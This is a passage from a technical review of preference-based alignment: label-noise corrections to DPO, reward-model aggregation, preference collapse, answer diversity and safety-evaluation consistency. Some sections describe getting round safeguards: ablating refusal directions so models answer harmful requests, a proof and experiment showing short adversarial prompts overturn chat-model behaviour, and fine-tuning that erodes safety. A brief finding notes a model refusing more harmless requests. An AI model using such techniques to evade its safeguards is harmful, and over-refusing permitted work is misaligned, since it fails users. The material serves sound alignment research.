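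Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, offer a loss for which a rough upper limit on e is enough:

−log( (exp(h) + a) / (exp(h) + 1) ), where a = e/(1 − e)

Setting a to 0 gives ordinary DPO. For larger values, the loss flattens when the policy strongly disagrees with a label, so that label has almost no further effect. The paper proves that setting e too high does not change the best solution, but the proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same response if there were no errors (p = 1). The paper suggests a = 0.8 as a default, which corresponds to an error rate of 44%. With this setting, the loss favours an unlimited score gap for any pair in which more than 56% of the labels agree. It would treat a real 60–40 split of opinion over the paracetamol answers as unanimity with some mistakes.

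### Experiments with random flips

Wang and colleagues tested their loss on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They trained the models on HH, a set of dialogues from Anthropic, and TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, with none, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's responses on 1,000 test prompts with those of the same model before preference training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

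In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on about 27,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF data set after flipping up to 30% of the safety labels. A safety classifier then judged the model's answers to 798 prompts. Their method, also called CompassDPO, uses the policy to look for suspicious labels. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses a limited number of labels that the policy strongly contradicts, and it caps the influence of the pairs with the highest losses.

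| Experiment | Flips | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: Llama-3.2-3B on HH, win rate | 0% → 40% | 85.4 → 69.8 | 88.0 → 84.4 | 90.8 → 85.6 |
| Same model on TL;DR, win rate | 0% → 40% | 72.2 → 56.1 | 85.9 → 77.3 | 86.3 → 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B on HH, win rate | 0% → 40% | 75.4 → 58.2 | 78.8 → 68.1 | 83.4 → 73.0 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B on TL;DR, win rate | 0% → 40% | 73.9 → 54.5 | 84.3 → 70.2 | 84.6 → 71.3 |
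| Liu and colleagues: Pythia-2.8B, unsafe responses (lower is better) | 0% → 30% | 57.1 → 69.1 | 57.8 → 65.7 | 13.0 → 22.1 |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by 16 to 19 points, while flipping 20% lowered it by only 5 to 9. The pretrained Pythia model gave unsafe responses to 73% of prompts before any alignment. Measured against that baseline, DPO with 30% of labels flipped kept only about a quarter of the safety improvement it had made with the original labels. A second classifier counted far fewer responses as unsafe (19% with the original labels and 25% with 30% of them flipped), but the proportional loss was similar.

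The algebra predicts that wrong labels weaken the learned preferences without changing their order, but DPO suffers more than this. One reason is that labels are scarce. By the formula above, 27,000 labels with 30% flipped carry about as much information on close pairs as 4,300 clean ones. Another reason is that each pair in these data sets has only one label, and a large network can memorise it even when it is wrong. DPO makes its strongest updates on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, and these often include wrongly labelled pairs. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three passes through the data, a small share of the pairs came to dominate the updates, while accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or fell.

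The corrected methods do better, but much of their advantage is present before any labels are flipped. On TL;DR with Llama, the loss from Wang and colleagues beats plain DPO by 14 points with no labels flipped and by 21 points with 40% flipped. They attribute the 14-point difference to errors already in the data. That may be right, but a loss that limits overfitting could also help with perfect labels. The decline in each method's performance as flips increase is more informative. By that measure, robust DPO, with e tuned for each condition, does about as well as the newer methods. On TL;DR with Llama, robust DPO and the loss from Wang and colleagues both fall by 9 points. In the safety experiment, the share of unsafe responses rises by 8 points with robust DPO and by 9 with CompassDPO.

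The LLM judge may also exaggerate the benefit. Wang and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 responses from the Qwen model trained on HH with 40% of its labels flipped. Their new loss beat plain DPO by 5 points according to the people and by 9 according to GPT-5.

Random flips also damage training that uses a separate reward model. In another experiment with Qwen on HH, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The policy won 55.0% of comparisons against the model it started from when the labels were original, but only 48.5% when 40% were flipped, so it was no better than the starting model. With a corrected reward model, it won 60.3% and 56.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model, refused more harmless requests when trained with CompassDPO than with plain DPO, which Liu and colleagues list as an open problem.

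### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips imitate human disagreement poorly, so these experiments may study an easier problem than learning from real annotators. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed mostly over features such as length and format. Random flips are equally likely on all pairs, including those where few people would choose the worse response. They also leave most labels correct for every kind of pair, which is when more data can help.

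Xu and colleagues make this criticism themselves and test a harsher kind of error. They used a model to give each pair a probability of error based on features such as the lengths of the two responses. They then reversed every label with a probability above 0.8, and adjusted the model so that this affected 10% to 40% of the data. This made all the labels wrong for the affected kinds of pair.

Their own method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability e_x for each pair while it trains the policy, and minimises

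−log( (1 − e_x) σ(h) + e_x (1 − σ(h)) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability of the recorded label, including the chance that it was flipped. A label with e_x = 0.5 has no effect on the policy, and one with e_x above 0.5 trains the policy toward the response the label rejected. Robust DPO cannot treat labels differently in this way because it applies the same e to every pair.

The table gives win rates for Pythia-1B, a very small model, on HH_Golden, a set of dialogues in which the preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The win rates are again measured against the model before preference training, but this time DeepSeek-V3 is the judge.

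| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Robust DPO | 77.3 | 82.8 | 53.6 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |

With only 10% of the labels reversed, DPO made the model much worse than it had been before training. None of the experiments with random flips shows such a large drop, though they also used different data and models. Reversed labels did less harm to a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a harder data set, UltraFeedback. Trained with DPO, it won 62.9% of comparisons with 20% of the labels reversed and 56.1% with 40% reversed, compared with 65.1% and 68.5% when trained with FA-DPO.

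However, the test favours FA-DPO. The researchers let its error model use only the lengths of the responses, to imitate a developer who does not know what causes the mistakes. But they had used length, among other features, to choose which labels to reverse, and had done so with a model of the same logistic form. Real annotators may make mistakes for reasons that no one has thought to measure.

Labels alone are not enough to distinguish errors from preferences. An observed preference rate of 0.42 fits a true preference of 0.9 with 60% of labels wrong, but it also fits a true preference of 0.42 with no errors. FA-DPO addresses this by starting with a period of ordinary DPO, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorise mistakes. In one test on HH_Golden, leaving out this period lowered the policy's accuracy in picking the better response from 98.6% to 85.0%. The paper's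 proofs also depend on a good starting point, because they show that the policy comes out right if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip probabilities come out right if the policy is accurate. If most annotators share a bias, the policy could learn it early on, and the method might then treat the labels of the few who got it right as errors.

Wang and colleagues reply to the objection with a milder test, in which labels are more likely to flip when a reward model gives the two responses similar scores. At an average flip rate of 40%, Qwen-3-1.7B on HH reached a win rate of 56.4% with plain DPO, 63.7% with robust DPO and 68.0% with their loss. With random flips, the win rates were 58.2%, 68.1% and 73.0%, so both corrections still helped in the milder test, but by less. In theory, their loss can handle flip rates that vary between pairs if the developer sets e at least as high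 as the worst rate. The worst rate must still be below one half, which excludes the case where the order reverses.

### How many training runs?

These experiments provide little evidence about how chance in training affects results. Wang and colleagues report no averages over seeds. Xu and colleagues average accuracy over five "runs", but each run tests the same trained model on a new sample of questions. Liu and colleagues repeated training five times to measure how long it took, but their table of results with flipped labels gives a single figure for each method and flip rate.

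On a test of 1,000 prompts, a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which covers only the variation within a run. The results show signs of further variation. When Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B with DPO on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose from 56.4% to 64.7% as the share of reversed labels increased from 20% to 30%, although accuracy fell. The seed or the particular set of labels they reversed could explain the increase in win rate.

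The damage to plain DPO is too large and too consistent across models and data sets to be explained by the random seed. The ranking of the corrections is less certain, because many of the differences between them are only 1 to 3 points and another run could reverse them. Tuning may also have helped the corrected methods a little, since Wang and colleagues tried three strengths of each correction in every condition, while plain DPO had no such setting.

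### Weighting labels by reliability

Researchers can also use the disagreement already in the data to give doubtful labels less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They assume that each pair of responses has a hidden true label (A, B or a tie), and that each annotator's probability of giving a particular label depends on the true one. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels from the votes, with more weight on reliable annotators, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from how well their votes match those estimates.

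The method weights each training pair by how much the reliable annotators agree, and a pair that divides them evenly still gets half the full weight. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, the method raised DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that corrects for response length, from 35.6% to 38.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the win rate rose by about 1 point, but the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell by 1 point.

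Most of the gain came from the new labels rather than the weights. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but used ordinary combined votes as labels, the Llama model scored 35.8%, barely above plain DPO. With the new labels and no weights, it scored 37.5%. Under the new labels, 29% of MultiPref was ties instead of 12%, and training excludes ties. The method thus works largely by discarding disputed pairs. This may be sensible if the disputes come from carelessness, but it also removes much of the evidence about where people differ.

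Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, assess the reliability of the answers being compared instead of the annotators. They argue that a comparison between two unreliable answers provides little information, whoever makes it. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's uncertainty into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including a correct one. The technique scores how unusual each answer is, for example by how low a probability the model assigns it. It then uses calibration data with known answers to choose a cutoff, and excludes any answer more unusual than that. The researchers build two such sets, with different guarantees, and weight each preference pair according to which set its two answers belong to.

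In tests with three models and three data sets, this weighting improved on ordinary training by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, with GPT-4o as the judge. The guarantee covers the answers, but not the labels or the policy's behaviour after training. For example, both paracetamol answers could be perfectly reliable, and the annotator could still have clicked the wrong one by accident.

Reliability weighting addresses the complaint about artificial errors, but it cannot distinguish an unreliable annotator from one with an unusual opinion. Suppose a few annotators consistently prefer the cautious paracetamol answer, and similar answers elsewhere, while most prefer the answer that gives the dose. Even if the few would repeat every choice a week later, so that their labels contained no noise, the algorithm from Huang and colleagues would still tend to rate them as unreliable, because they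 often disagree with its estimate of the hidden true label. Huang and colleagues say the hidden label is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one correct answer, but the policy trains on that label alone. A higher benchmark score would not reveal the problem, since the benchmark does not measure whether the cautious users got the answer they wanted.

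## What a single reward score and a single network cannot represent

Suppose a developer could remove every accidental label and collect unlimited comparisons from everyone who will use the model. It would then know exactly what share of people prefer each response to each alternative. It would still have to turn those shares into one score per response, train one policy on the scores, and store that policy in a network of limited size. Researchers have proved that each of these steps can lose something that more labels would not restore. The proofs hold only for systems that meet their assumptions, so measurements of real models are needed to show how much a limit matters.

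### How a score pools different preferences

Take three answers to the paracetamol question. Answer a states the daily limit, b asks about liver disease and other medicines before stating it, and c refers the user to a pharmacist. Suppose 51% of people rank them a, b, c and the other 49% rank them b, c, a. Answer a beats both b and c in head-to-head votes, with 51% each time. A reward model trained on these preferences still gives b the highest score.

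Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that such a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. Answer a averages 51%. Answer b wins 49% of comparisons with a and all comparisons with c, so it averages 74.5%. Answer c averages 24.5%.

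The result follows from how training fits the scores. If a response wins more comparisons than its score predicts, training raises the score, and if it wins fewer, training lowers it. The scores settle when, for every response i,

Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ P(i preferred to j)

where both sums run over the other responses j. The right-hand side is the response's total of actual wins, and a response with more wins needs a higher score to match them. Solving these equations for the example puts b 0.71 above a, and a 0.80 above c.

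| Comparison | Share of people | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 51% | 33% |
| a preferred to c | 51% | 69% |
| b preferred to c | 100% | 82% |

The scores get all three shares wrong, and the first one in the wrong direction, but no other scores fit the data better. If the reference policy assigns the three answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the best policy outputs b 99.9% of the time.

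Answer b may well be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 49% of people rank a last. But the developer has adopted a particular voting rule without deciding to. The outcome also depends on which responses people compare. If the data contained only a and b, a would score 0.04 higher than b. Adding c puts b ahead of a, although nobody prefers c to b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who understood this would have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the supporters of *a* claimed to rank the answers *a*, *c*, *b*, the Borda counts would be 51% for *a*, 50% for *c* and 49% for *b*, and *a* would win.

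The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real data sets meet none of these conditions exactly. Small departures would not change the ranking in the example, because a would overtake b only if comparisons between a and b were about 25 times as common as each of the other two kinds. But a real reward model's exact ranking will generally depend on the mix of pairs and on how the network generalises between them.

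### Strength of preference

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, but for the others this information could decide whether they can afford to go. Suppose that reading about the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10 points, for an average gain of 1.2 points. If the 20% gained only 1 point, there would be an average loss of 0.6 points, yet everyone would choose the same responses in both cases.

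No method that uses only the choices can distinguish the two cases, so even unlimited comparisons do not reveal which response is better on average. The paper proves this in general. It also proves that if individual opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average benefit. This condition may roughly hold for small differences in taste, but not for the Pell Grant, where one response matters enormously to a few people.

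This limit applies to any current model trained only on which response people preferred. Asking annotators whether their preference is slight or significant, as MultiPref does, recovers some of the missing information. But annotators with equally strong preferences may choose different labels, and the labels alone can't show when this happens.

### A distribution in place of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe all these cases as hidden context, which is anything that affects the annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income or the instructions they were following. They address it with a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. A wide distribution indicates that people may judge the response very differently.

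They tested the idea on HH, the Anthropic dialogues. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input does not include which criterion they used. The researchers then gave the model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

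| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | More helpful response identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, a cautious estimate of how badly someone might rate them. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. Ranking this way lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points compared with the single score. A second version, which predicted a mean and a variance, reduced the harmful choices only to 20.3%.

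These measurements cover reward models on one data set, and the researchers did not train a policy on the new scores. A cautious ranking also penalises any response that some people strongly dislike, whether or not they have a good reason, so a frank answer about paracetamol could lose to a vague one. The table does not measure this drawback. The ranking also relies on the model identifying disputed responses, which distributional models did only moderately well on the divisive pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

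### Preferences that go in a circle

In the paracetamol example, there was at least one answer that a majority preferred to each alternative. In other cases there may be no such answer. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers, from best to worst, as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a.

No set of scores can represent this cycle. Each preference would require a score gap of log 2 = 0.69, but the gaps r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. If the groups are slightly unequal, at 36%, 32% and 32%, answer a scores about 0.05 higher than b and 0.11 higher than c. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the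 usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.01, the best policy would choose answer a more than 99% of the time, although 64% of people prefer c to a.

This limit is arithmetic, so it applies to every reward model with a single score. How much it matters depends on how often people's preferences about responses form cycles, which the arithmetic does not show. Developers can avoid assuming a single ranking by training policies to win comparisons against one another. Slocum and colleagues object that these methods need complicated multi-agent reinforcement learning.

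### The loss to a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how much a particular group loses when the developer trains one policy on everyone's pooled preferences. They define the loss as the difference, measured by the group's own reward function, between the best policy for that group and the policy it gets. They prove that

loss ≥ constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is simply the distance between their preferences. A group that makes up 10% of the population then has a guaranteed loss nine times as large as the other 90%.

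The paper calls this an impossibility result, but the theorem sets a minimum loss whose size depends on the constant. The constant reflects β and properties of the features from which the reward model computes its score, so the theorem shows that the loss is above zero, but not that it is large in any given system. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for the pooled reward. An experiment with film reviews used a constructed majority that cared about positive sentiment and a constructed minority that cared about brevity. The policy trained on a single reward produced very positive sentences and ignored brevity.

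The paper's remedy is to learn several reward models. An algorithm alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting a reward model to each group. Training then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off. According to the paper, this served both groups better than existing methods in experiments with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

The developer has to train more reward models and decide how many groups to look for. Maximizing the benefit of the worst-off group also ignores group size. Suppose 90% of people want the dose, 10% want a referral, and each group's benefit is how often it gets its preferred answer. The worst-off group then does best when the policy gives each answer half the time, and this would be true even if the minority were 1%. Comparing rewards between groups also requires knowing how much each group cares, which preference comparisons do not record.

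All these limits become weaker if the prompt reveals what the user wants, because the context is then no longer hidden.

### Why preference training narrows the range of answers

The best policy exaggerates whatever preference the score does represent, as when a 60–40 majority became 98% at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues express this in terms of the share p of people who prefer a response. When there are two possible responses,

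π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the policy raises each share to the tenth power, so an 80–20 split becomes about a million to one. Even weak preferences are amplified. If 55% of people prefer one of two synonyms, the best policy uses it 88% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and proves that it can occur even with a perfect reward model.

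Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy produces text that the reference policy would find unlikely. Ordinary training gives both terms the same weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight α, which makes the best policy proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α). With α = 1 and equal reference probabilities, an 80–20 preference produces an 80–20 policy.

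Setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 lowers quality. A response that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference policy is penalized by a factor of only about 8, so strange text is much more likely to appear. Slocum and colleagues found that a value between the two extremes worked best. They suggest label noise as one reason, since annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH and a policy that exaggerates the majority preference cancels some random mistakes. To choose the value, the developer again needs to know how much of the disagreement is noise.

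*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), however, reports that answers on planning tasks became steadily less varied without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved some variety. The two findings are compatible, because the penalty at its usual strength is still too weak to keep the original proportions.

Unlimited feedback would not solve the problem and could preserve another cause of narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that annotators tend to favour text to which a pretrained model already assigns a high probability, even between equally correct responses. A perfectly estimated reward would therefore still favour conventional answers. According to the same paper, narrowing is not inevitable, and answers can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

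### How much narrower real models are

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A post-trained model answered each question ten times at the standard sampling temperature of 1, with a limit of 40 tokens per answer. Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring characters. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

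To find out what caused this, Liu compared versions of the same models before and after post-training on the first 200 questions.

| Model and stage | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pretrained | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, after all post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
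| After DPO as well (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Post-training clearly made Qwen's answers more alike, but the evidence that preference training was responsible is weaker than Liu suggests. Qwen's developers have not published the intermediate version needed to separate the effects of the stages. In the Mistral series, the 1.5% and 4.0% correspond to three and eight questions, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups by as much as DPO did. In the Llama series, the later stages partly reversed the decline.

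Zephyr also shows that real training can stop far short of the theoretical optimum. It was trained with β = 0.1, at which the best policy would turn most clear preferences into near-certainties, yet Zephyr still gave about eight different answers out of ten. But some methods can get close to the optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward a policy can achieve at each distance from the reference policy, assuming an ideal reward model. In its tests on safety and summarization, generating several responses and keeping the best one nearly reached that limit.

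The figures in Liu's study depend heavily on what counts as the same answer. Grouping answers by embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning, raised the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 40% to 79%. Requiring answers to logically imply each other lowered the share to between 6% and 9% on the 200 questions. Raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens also lowered the share for Qwen, from 32% to 8% on 50 questions. Liu also compared two embedding models. Both put similarly high shares of questions into a single group, but their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu takes this as independent confirmation, but it could equally mean that at least one of the models was not measuring similarity of meaning, although a correlation is hard to detect when most counts are the same.

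The study has one author and covers small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to check a claim by Jiang and colleagues that different language models converge on the same ideas. When asked 50 times each for a metaphor about time, the models compared time to a river in 80.5% of their responses, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried. They also found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas were similar enough to pass Jiang and colleagues' threshold for convergence because they answered the same prompt. Actual pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Because the researchers had no human answers or pretrained models for comparison, their results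 cannot show how much of it comes from post-training. Changing the prompt alone made the responses more varied.

### Why agreement between answers can mislead

Many methods estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times. One of these, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 if they are split evenly between two meanings.

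Suppose a pretrained model gives a correct answer 40% of the time and a popular misconception 60% of the time, and preference training raises the misconception's share to 98%. The chance that ten samples all repeat the misconception rises from 0.6% to 82%. The samples agree more because training sharpened the policy, not because the model gained new evidence about the facts.

When every answer falls into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot help find errors. Liu reports an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions, which follows from the definition. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens while it writes a single answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions, slightly better than chance. Over all 790 questions, token entropy reached 0.599 and semantic entropy reached 0.548.

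On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, answer length predicted errors better (0.849) than token entropy did (0.724). The post-trained models still contain some information about their own mistakes, but repeated sampling recovers little of it on factual questions, so ten matching answers from such a model do not amount to ten independent confirmations.

### Features that share directions

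A network represents its input at each layer as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its activations. Researchers think of this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and of a feature, such as "the user mentions a medicine", as a direction in the space. A space with 4,096 dimensions can fit at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

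Superposition causes interference between features. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and the network can ignore negative values. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference between two features is typically about 0.016, but if 100 others are active, it typically adds up to about 0.16.

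In any network with more features than dimensions, training that changes the response to one feature may slightly change the response to others. More feedback would not remove this limit, because it would not add dimensions. This limit alone does not show which features interfere in a particular model, or whether the interference ever affects an important decision.

### Refusal in a few directions

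Refusal is a more concrete example of how a trained network represents behaviour. Researchers can add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove their component along it (ablation). If adding a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, the direction helps control refusal.

Two papers tested whether a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for sets of directions that produce refusal in any positive combination. It found such sets with up to five dimensions in every model it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the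 directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest.

Steering along each of these directions nevertheless gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The 2026 paper attributes this to a shared core of features that determine whether the model refuses, with further features for each category that shape how the refusal sounds. If so, steering a model to refuse fewer questions about paracetamol could also make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

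These measurements show that the models tested had not fully separated their refusals, and anyone who can edit a model's activations can exploit that. Because the measurements were made on finished models, they do not prove that a network must represent refusal this way. Training could in principle teach separate rules for medicines and weapons.

### A fixed number of steps

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Some problems need more steps as the input gets longer. Suppose a model reads a list of bed swaps among five patients and has to say who ends up in the third bed. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve this for lists of every length in a single pass. Even with unlimited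 correct training examples, the model would still fail on some lists.

The limit applies to inputs that can grow without bound, and a given network may handle every list it receives in practice. A model can also write intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token takes another pass through the layers, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. The proof therefore describes a mostly idealised case for models that reason in text. It is more relevant to a standard reward model, which reads a response and scores it in one pass.

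### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that lowering the probability of a behaviour is not enough to prevent it in every context. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good

Post-training makes the weight w of the badly behaved generator very small. But the weight changes when the model reads a prompt, just as a detective's suspicion changes with each new clue. If each sentence of the prompt is much more typical of P_bad than of P_good, the odds in favour of P_bad grow after n sentences to roughly

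w / (1 − w) · exp(d · n)

where d measures how distinguishable the two generators are per sentence. If w is one in a million and d is 5, three sentences are enough to bring the odds to about 3 to 1. The theorem states that some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P_bad, and that its length needs to grow only with log(1/w)/d. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than a sentence and a half in this example.

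Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for common safeguards. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required prompt length by an amount proportional to its own length. Generating n responses and choosing the best adds only log(n)/d sentences. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for P_good, so the user has to write more.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad generator must have some weight, remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes, and behave badly after every possible prompt. The prompt must also fit in the context window. Language models normally give every text a probability above zero, so training cannot reduce the probability of bad behaviour to exactly zero, but this does not satisfy the other conditions. If training taught a model to become more cautious when a prompt contains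 a long series of harmful statements, the bad generator would no longer behave badly after every prompt, and the proof would not apply. The proof also does not cover a separate filter that blocks the model's output.

There is no known way to extract the two generators from a model, so in tests on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, the researchers used the chat model as the good generator and a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as the bad one. Prompts sampled from the bad copy overturned the chat model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length their formula gave, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism for that model and the two behaviours tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. It does not show whether a newer model trained to resist such prompts would still meet the theorem's assumptions, or how long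 a prompt would have to be to change that model's behaviour.

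## Repeated tests and repeated training of the same model

Researchers train the same model more than once to measure how much the results differ between training runs, which a proof about the limits of training does not show. They also have to test each trained model several times, or they could mistake randomness in its answers for a difference in training.

### Testing one model many times

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. An LLM judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help.

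Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The average was 24.9%, or 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal. These rates rise with the number of answers per request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one other label is 23% in five independent answers and 64% in 20. The flip rate therefore measures how many requests a model ever handles inconsistently, and it overstates how often a single test would mislead.

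For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen estimated that a single test would give the wrong label for about 7.5% of requests, because one answer chosen at random matched the most common label among the 20 answers for only 92.5%. A majority vote over three answers matched it for 95.1%, and over ten answers for 97.8%. These match rates are slightly too high, because the chosen answers are among the 20 that determine the most common label. When Larsen compared only answers given at the same temperature, a single answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

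Most of these errors cancel out in an overall score. If a model answers each of 876 requests once, and each answer independently has an average 7.5% chance of differing from the usual one, the standard deviation of the overall refusal rate is at most 0.9 percentage points. The total can therefore stay almost the same between runs while dozens of individual verdicts change.

The unstable requests were also concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear.

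Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests received different labels across five attempts. Some of this variation came from the hardware, which can make a model produce different text from the same input. Llama gave five identical answers to 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 apparent changes of decision occurred only because the judge labeled identical answers differently.

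### Fine-tuning with a different seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated both the training and the test in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled.

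Fine-tuning on harmless data made the models fulfil substantially more unsafe requests in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The difference between seeds was largest for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset, when the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

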